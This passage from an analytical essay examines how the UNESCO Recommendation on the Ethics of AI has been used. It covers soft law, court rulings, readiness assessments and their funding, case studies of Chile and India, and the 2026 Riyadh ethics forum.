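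Courts offer a quicker route. In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a judge's use of ChatGPT in a case about an autistic child's health care costs, citing the Recommendation among other international standards. The court found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached a decision before consulting the chatbot. It also ordered the judiciary's governing council to issue guidelines on AI, which the council did that December. UNESCO's text helped shape a binding order, but the order's legal force came from Colombia's constitution.

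Soft law can also develop into customary international law, which binds states without a treaty. This happens only when states consistently follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Russia's phrase "on a voluntary basis" may therefore matter, since a government that applies a text on those terms does little to show that it feels legally bound.

### Soft law in place of binding law

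The opposite worry is that a government with a voluntary text will feel less need for a law. Some delegations had a similar fear in 2021, that people might come to see human rights as unfit for the purpose and replace them with ethics, and they insisted on wording that put human rights law first.

Russia's position on the preamble gave the critics a better example. The draft described ethical standards as helping to harmonise legal norms on AI. Some states objected that nobody had a mandate for harmonisation and that variety might be useful, so the meeting changed the wording to "developing AI-related norms". Russia still had reservations, arguing that it was premature to talk of developing norms before the world had adopted ethical standards.

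In December 2020, the Council of Europe's feasibility study instead found existing rules inadequate and called for a new legal framework, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law*, a primer written to accompany the study (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021). Many governments had by then endorsed the non-binding AI principles of the OECD or the G20. European governments then negotiated a treaty and the EU passed a statute, but both projects were under way before UNESCO adopted its text, so they offer little evidence about governments that had no such plans.

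At the United Nations, soft law has so far led mainly to more soft law. On 6 October 2026 the Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states, adopted Resolution 63/15 without a vote. Human rights lawyer Yuval Shany calls it the Council's first detailed resolution devoted only to AI and human rights in *Towards a global AI human rights law?* (Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI). Thirteen states from four UN regions sponsored it. The preamble lists UNESCO's work among the sources of human rights standards for AI, and the resolution affirms that international law applies to the design and use of AI systems.

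Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it "falls short in several ways". Like the Recommendation, it is not legally binding. A defender can count it as progress, because governments are repeating the same standards in the Human Rights Council, and such repetition has sometimes come before a treaty. But the Council had already passed resolutions on digital technology and human rights in 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2025, and none produced a binding agreement on AI.

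## What governments have done with it: readiness assessments, reports and laws

The case for the Recommendation depends more on whether governments change their policies because of it than on further resolutions. If they do, its lack of legal force matters less. UNESCO's main evidence of such changes comes from its readiness assessments, which were under way in more than 70 countries by late 2025.

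### How a readiness assessment works

UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) sets out how countries are assessed. A government can request an assessment, or UNESCO's headquarters and field offices can propose one, but assessments take place only in "interested Member States". UNESCO seeks political support from senior officials and helps set up a national team, ideally with members from several ministries, universities, civil society and business. An independent consultant or research organisation carries out the assessment with the team's help.

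The questionnaire has five parts, which UNESCO calls dimensions.

| Dimension | Examples of what the team looks at |
|---|---|
| Legal | Whether the national AI strategy has a budget; whether the country has binding AI rules, and whether anyone has checked that they work |
| Social and cultural | Diversity and equality; public trust; environmental, health and cultural policy |
| Scientific and educational | AI-related PhDs per head; share of schools with internet access |
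| Economic | Share of job vacancies that require AI skills; company spending on AI services |
| Technical | Access to electricity; distance to the nearest data centre |

Some questions are directly about the Recommendation's provisions for states. One is whether the government tells people when an AI system profiles them or makes decisions about them in public services, as paragraph 38 recommends in cases such as a failed benefit claim. Many others are about whether a country can build or use AI. A state with fast broadband and many computer scientists would look well prepared on those questions even if its police ran a mass surveillance system.

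UNESCO does not rank countries or set a pass mark, which probably makes governments more willing to take part but also means that none of them can fail.

Towards the end, the team presents a draft report at a workshop and collects comments from a wider group. UNESCO then publishes the final report online with a roadmap of suggested next steps, which it draws up in consultation with the government. Involving ministries this closely makes them more likely to find the advice practical, but it also gives a government a say in its own assessment, which an outside auditor would try to avoid.

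A government that ignores its roadmap faces no penalty, and a later reassessment by UNESCO is optional. The main pressure comes from publication, because journalists and opposition politicians can quote a list of gaps that the government helped to compile. For example, the *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) reports no finalised national AI strategy, some fragmentation in the roles of public bodies and a need for specific laws on AI procurement, according to its summary in the OECD's policy database.

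Many of the assessment findings UNESCO highlights concern economic development, not the misuse of AI. In a submission to a UN commission on science and technology, UNESCO (2025) noted that 17% of people in rural Kenya had internet connections, against 44% in urban areas, and that Indonesia spent only 0.2% of its GDP on research and development. UNESCO had reason to choose such examples, since the commission had asked about science and innovation, but they still show that an assessment can cover subjects far from the Recommendation's most contentious ones, such as surveillance.

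### The ethical impact assessment

UNESCO's other tool, the ethical impact assessment, examines one AI system instead of a whole country. For example, a ministry considering an algorithm to score benefit claims would describe the system, ask whether the task needs AI, and identify whom the system might harm. The ministry would then work through the Recommendation's principles one at a time.

There is much less evidence that governments use this tool. UNESCO presents it at the final workshop of a readiness assessment so that the national team can discuss adopting it, and the European Commission is funding a project to pilot both tools in 18 countries. These show that officials have heard of the tool, but a published assessment that led a ministry to change or cancel a system would be better evidence of use.

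### Who pays, and who else is asking

The scale of each readiness assessment depends on the money available, and much of that comes from outside UNESCO's regular budget. UNESCO's 2025 submission describes three main sources.

| Funder | Countries covered by its projects |
|---|---|
| Government of Japan | 24 |
| European Commission | 18 |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity | 15 |

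If no country appears under two funders, these projects account for 57 countries, or roughly four fifths of the total. The funders also influence where assessments take place, since Japan's money is for Africa and small island states. This does not show that they influence the findings, but the programme would shrink quickly if one or two of them stopped funding it.

UNESCO acknowledged in its *Strategic Results Report, 2024* (2024) that it had not fully met its funding target for implementing the Recommendation, which limited the help it could offer. The American withdrawal will make it harder to fund this work, as the return of the United States had added $150.8 million to UNESCO's regular budget for 2024–2025. Gaeimelwe Goitsemang, an inspector with the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, found in *Review of management and administration* (2026) that voluntary contributions had become central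 to keeping the organisation running.

UNESCO's readiness assessment also competes with another UN tool, the AI Landscape Assessment from the UN Development Programme (UNDP), which covers some of the same topics, including infrastructure, skills and ethics. UNESCO, UNDP and the UN's telecommunications agency have committed to using their assessment tools to support governments, but have kept the tools separate. A small ministry may therefore have to answer similar questions twice.

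### How many countries have taken part

UNESCO's figures are easy to misread because they mix countries that have started an assessment with countries that have finished one. In its 2024 results report, UNESCO wrote that 50 countries "have so far implemented" the methodology. At about the same time, *RAM Methodology*, an article from the Latin American AI Index (indicelatam.cl), described about 50 countries as working with it. Chile had been the first country to publish a report, and Uruguay, the Dominican Republic and Cuba had yet to publish theirs, so the 50 included many unfinished assessments.

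The same caution applies to the November 2025 figure of more than 70 countries, since UNESCO described the methodology as "currently being implemented" in them. The increase shows that governments are willing to be assessed and donors are willing to pay, but it reveals little about what the governments did afterwards.

A readiness assessment is also separate from the report that UNESCO's Constitution requires each member state to submit. In the first round of reporting on the Recommendation on Open Science, which the General Conference adopted at the same session as the AI text, 77 countries reported, about two fifths of the membership. Fewer than a third reported on the older cultural recommendations. If a similar share reported on AI as on open science, most governments would still be in breach of this duty.

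### Chile

Chile is UNESCO's favourite example. UNESCO hired Foresight, a Chilean consultancy, which worked with the science ministry and finished the readiness assessment in under a year. A commission of several ministries used the questionnaire to examine the state's own position on AI, and workshops in six parts of the country drew 300 participants.

The assessors recommended that Chile prioritise laws on data protection and cybersecurity, and that it write AI strategies for municipalities. They also called for retraining for workers, a specialised body to oversee the country's AI policy, and more study of AI's effects on culture and the environment. Several of these changes followed, but most had begun before the recommendations were made.

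| What followed | Reason to credit the assessment | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity law, passed in December 2023 | The assessors recommended it | The bill had been in Congress since March 2022, before UNESCO launched the methodology |
| Data protection law, published in December 2024 | The assessors recommended it | The bill dated from 2017 |
| Updated national AI policy, May 2024 | The science minister said the recommendations helped to focus it | The assessment coincided with an update of the policy |
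| Government AI bill, May 2024 | The minister said it used the findings | Members of Congress had proposed an AI bill in April 2023 |

UNESCO's 2024 results report says the assessment "catalysed transformative change" and presents the cybersecurity law as a result of its recommendations. The dates do not support this, because Congress was already considering the bill when the assessors made their recommendations. At most, the recommendations strengthened the case for passing it. UNESCO was more careful in its 2025 submission, which lists the law, the new cybersecurity agency and a relaunched open data portal as steps Chile took "after conducting" the assessment.

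The Recommendation's influence on the AI bill is harder to judge. The bill sorts AI systems by the level of risk they pose and combines regulation with self-regulation. The minister described it as consistent with the Recommendation, and it may well be. But sorting systems by risk is the central idea of the EU's AI Act, so UNESCO's text was probably not the main model for the bill's structure.

Chile's updated AI policy is the best evidence of real influence. Aisén Etcheverry, then the science minister, said that the recommendations had helped with cultural and social effects, ethical principles, and responsibility and transparency. José Guridi, a co-founder of Foresight, said that the process had started discussions about areas Chile had overlooked. indicelatam.cl reports that the new policy incorporated all the recommendations.

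The assessment probably changed what the policy covered. UNESCO, its contractor and the minister all had reasons to call the project a success, but their claim about the policy is modest and specific, and it fits the timing. The assessment may not have changed how Chilean public bodies use AI, because a policy can include a recommendation that nobody carries out.

### India

India is a harder test because it is a large country with a substantial AI industry. UNESCO and India's IT ministry released their readiness report at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The assessors consulted more than 600 people from government, universities, business and civil society over eighteen months, with funding from the McGovern Foundation, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment*. The law firm Ikigai Law was the implementing partner, according to Digital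 Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI*.

The assessors' main findings included that India has about 16% of the world's AI talent and has filed more than 86,000 AI-related patents since 2010. They also saw progress in multilingual AI and digital public services. These findings point to a strong industry but don't show that it is ethical. The criticisms were closer to the Recommendation's purpose. India needed stronger legal frameworks, better coordination between national and regional authorities, and measures to stop AI from widening social inequalities. The assessors also called for wider access to high-quality datasets and for help with changes in the workforce.

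The report, which carries the IT ministry's name, calls for a stronger legal framework. Three months earlier, in November 2025, the ministry had published AI governance guidelines in which it relied mainly on existing laws and saw no need for a separate AI statute at that stage. The two positions are compatible if the government means to amend existing laws, but a general AI statute would be a change of course.

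Even then, it would be hard to credit UNESCO. Indian courts, industry and campaigners were also putting pressure on the government, and the consultations ran while officials were working on the guidelines, so either could have influenced the other. The assessment's clearest product so far is a public list of shortcomings that the ministry has endorsed.

### Other national strategies and independent indices

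UNESCO also says that the national AI strategies of Nigeria, Kenya and Ghana draw on the Recommendation. A reference to UNESCO in a strategy would show that the drafters knew the text, but governments often cite several international frameworks, including ones that did not affect their decisions. In Ghana's case, UNESCO was one of several possible influences, because work on the strategy began in 2022 with help from Germany's development agency and Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments and companies.

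The Recommendation may also influence governments indirectly. UNESCO has given money and advice for the African Union's continental AI strategy, using what it learned from 28 African readiness assessments. A government that followed the strategy could adopt some of UNESCO's ideas without mentioning the Recommendation, so counting citations could understate the Recommendation's effect as well as exaggerate it.

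Independent indices assess governments without relying on UNESCO's own account. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American research and advocacy group, publishes a yearly comparison of national AI policies, which covers whether each country has endorsed the Recommendation and whether it is implementing it. All of UNESCO's members endorsed the text in 2021, so countries differ only on implementation, which the group's researchers assess using their own judgement.

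The first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, published in 2024, covered 138 countries and found that having a national AI policy did not guarantee protection for human rights. A new strategy, in Chile or anywhere else, is therefore not proof of success.

Neither index can show whether the Recommendation caused a country's good results. An EU member may score well on human oversight because the AI Act requires it. A fairer test would compare countries before and after their readiness assessments with similar countries that had none. That comparison would still be biased, because governments volunteer for the assessments and those that do are probably more interested in AI policy to begin with.

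### What UNESCO measures

UNESCO has been fairly open about how little it can prove. For 2020 to 2023, the years its results report covers, its member states adopted no indicators for outcomes, such as changes in a country's laws or in how its officials use AI. UNESCO tracked outputs instead, such as the number of countries it had helped. It also admitted that it had set some targets so cautiously that many indicators showed very high performance, and that its monitoring system was 20 years old.

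These admissions weaken the claims UNESCO makes about Chile in the same report. The assessments may still have succeeded, because an organisation that does not measure outcomes will miss its successes as well as its failures.

UNESCO promised a better monitoring framework for 2026–2029. Goitsemang, using information up to August 2025, found that UNESCO had improved its evaluations but did not yet use the findings systematically in its planning. Goitsemang also found poor coordination between headquarters and the field offices, which are responsible for delivering readiness assessments in each country.

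### The Riyadh forum

UNESCO's main regular gathering on the Recommendation is its Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, first held in 2022. The fourth took place in Riyadh from 15 to 17 September 2026. Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026) reports that UNESCO's deputy head, Åsa Regnér, said at the opening that governance was struggling to keep up with AI and that the forum would look at how to put ethical principles into practice.

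Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and ICAIRE, a Saudi-based centre for AI research and ethics, issued the forum's joint statement. It called for more international cooperation to develop and use AI ethically, safely and sustainably, according to Alyaum's *بيان دولي من الرياض يدعو لتعزيز التعاون في تطوير الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). As a call from the three organisers, it places no duty on the other governments that attended. The 2024 forum in Slovenia went further by producing promises from eight named organisations, but those were also unenforceable.

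Saudi Arabia, which hosted UNESCO's AI ethics forum in Riyadh, also used it to report on its own policies. Abdullah Alghamdi, the head of the Saudi data and AI authority, told the 1,200 participants that his country's 2022 AI ethics principles were in line with the Recommendation, according to Xinhua's *بدء أعمال منتدى اليونسكو العالمي لأخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي في الرياض* (2026). He argued that countries should start from common principles but adapt their policies to national priorities and cultural contexts. The Recommendation gives no outside body the power to judge such adaptations.
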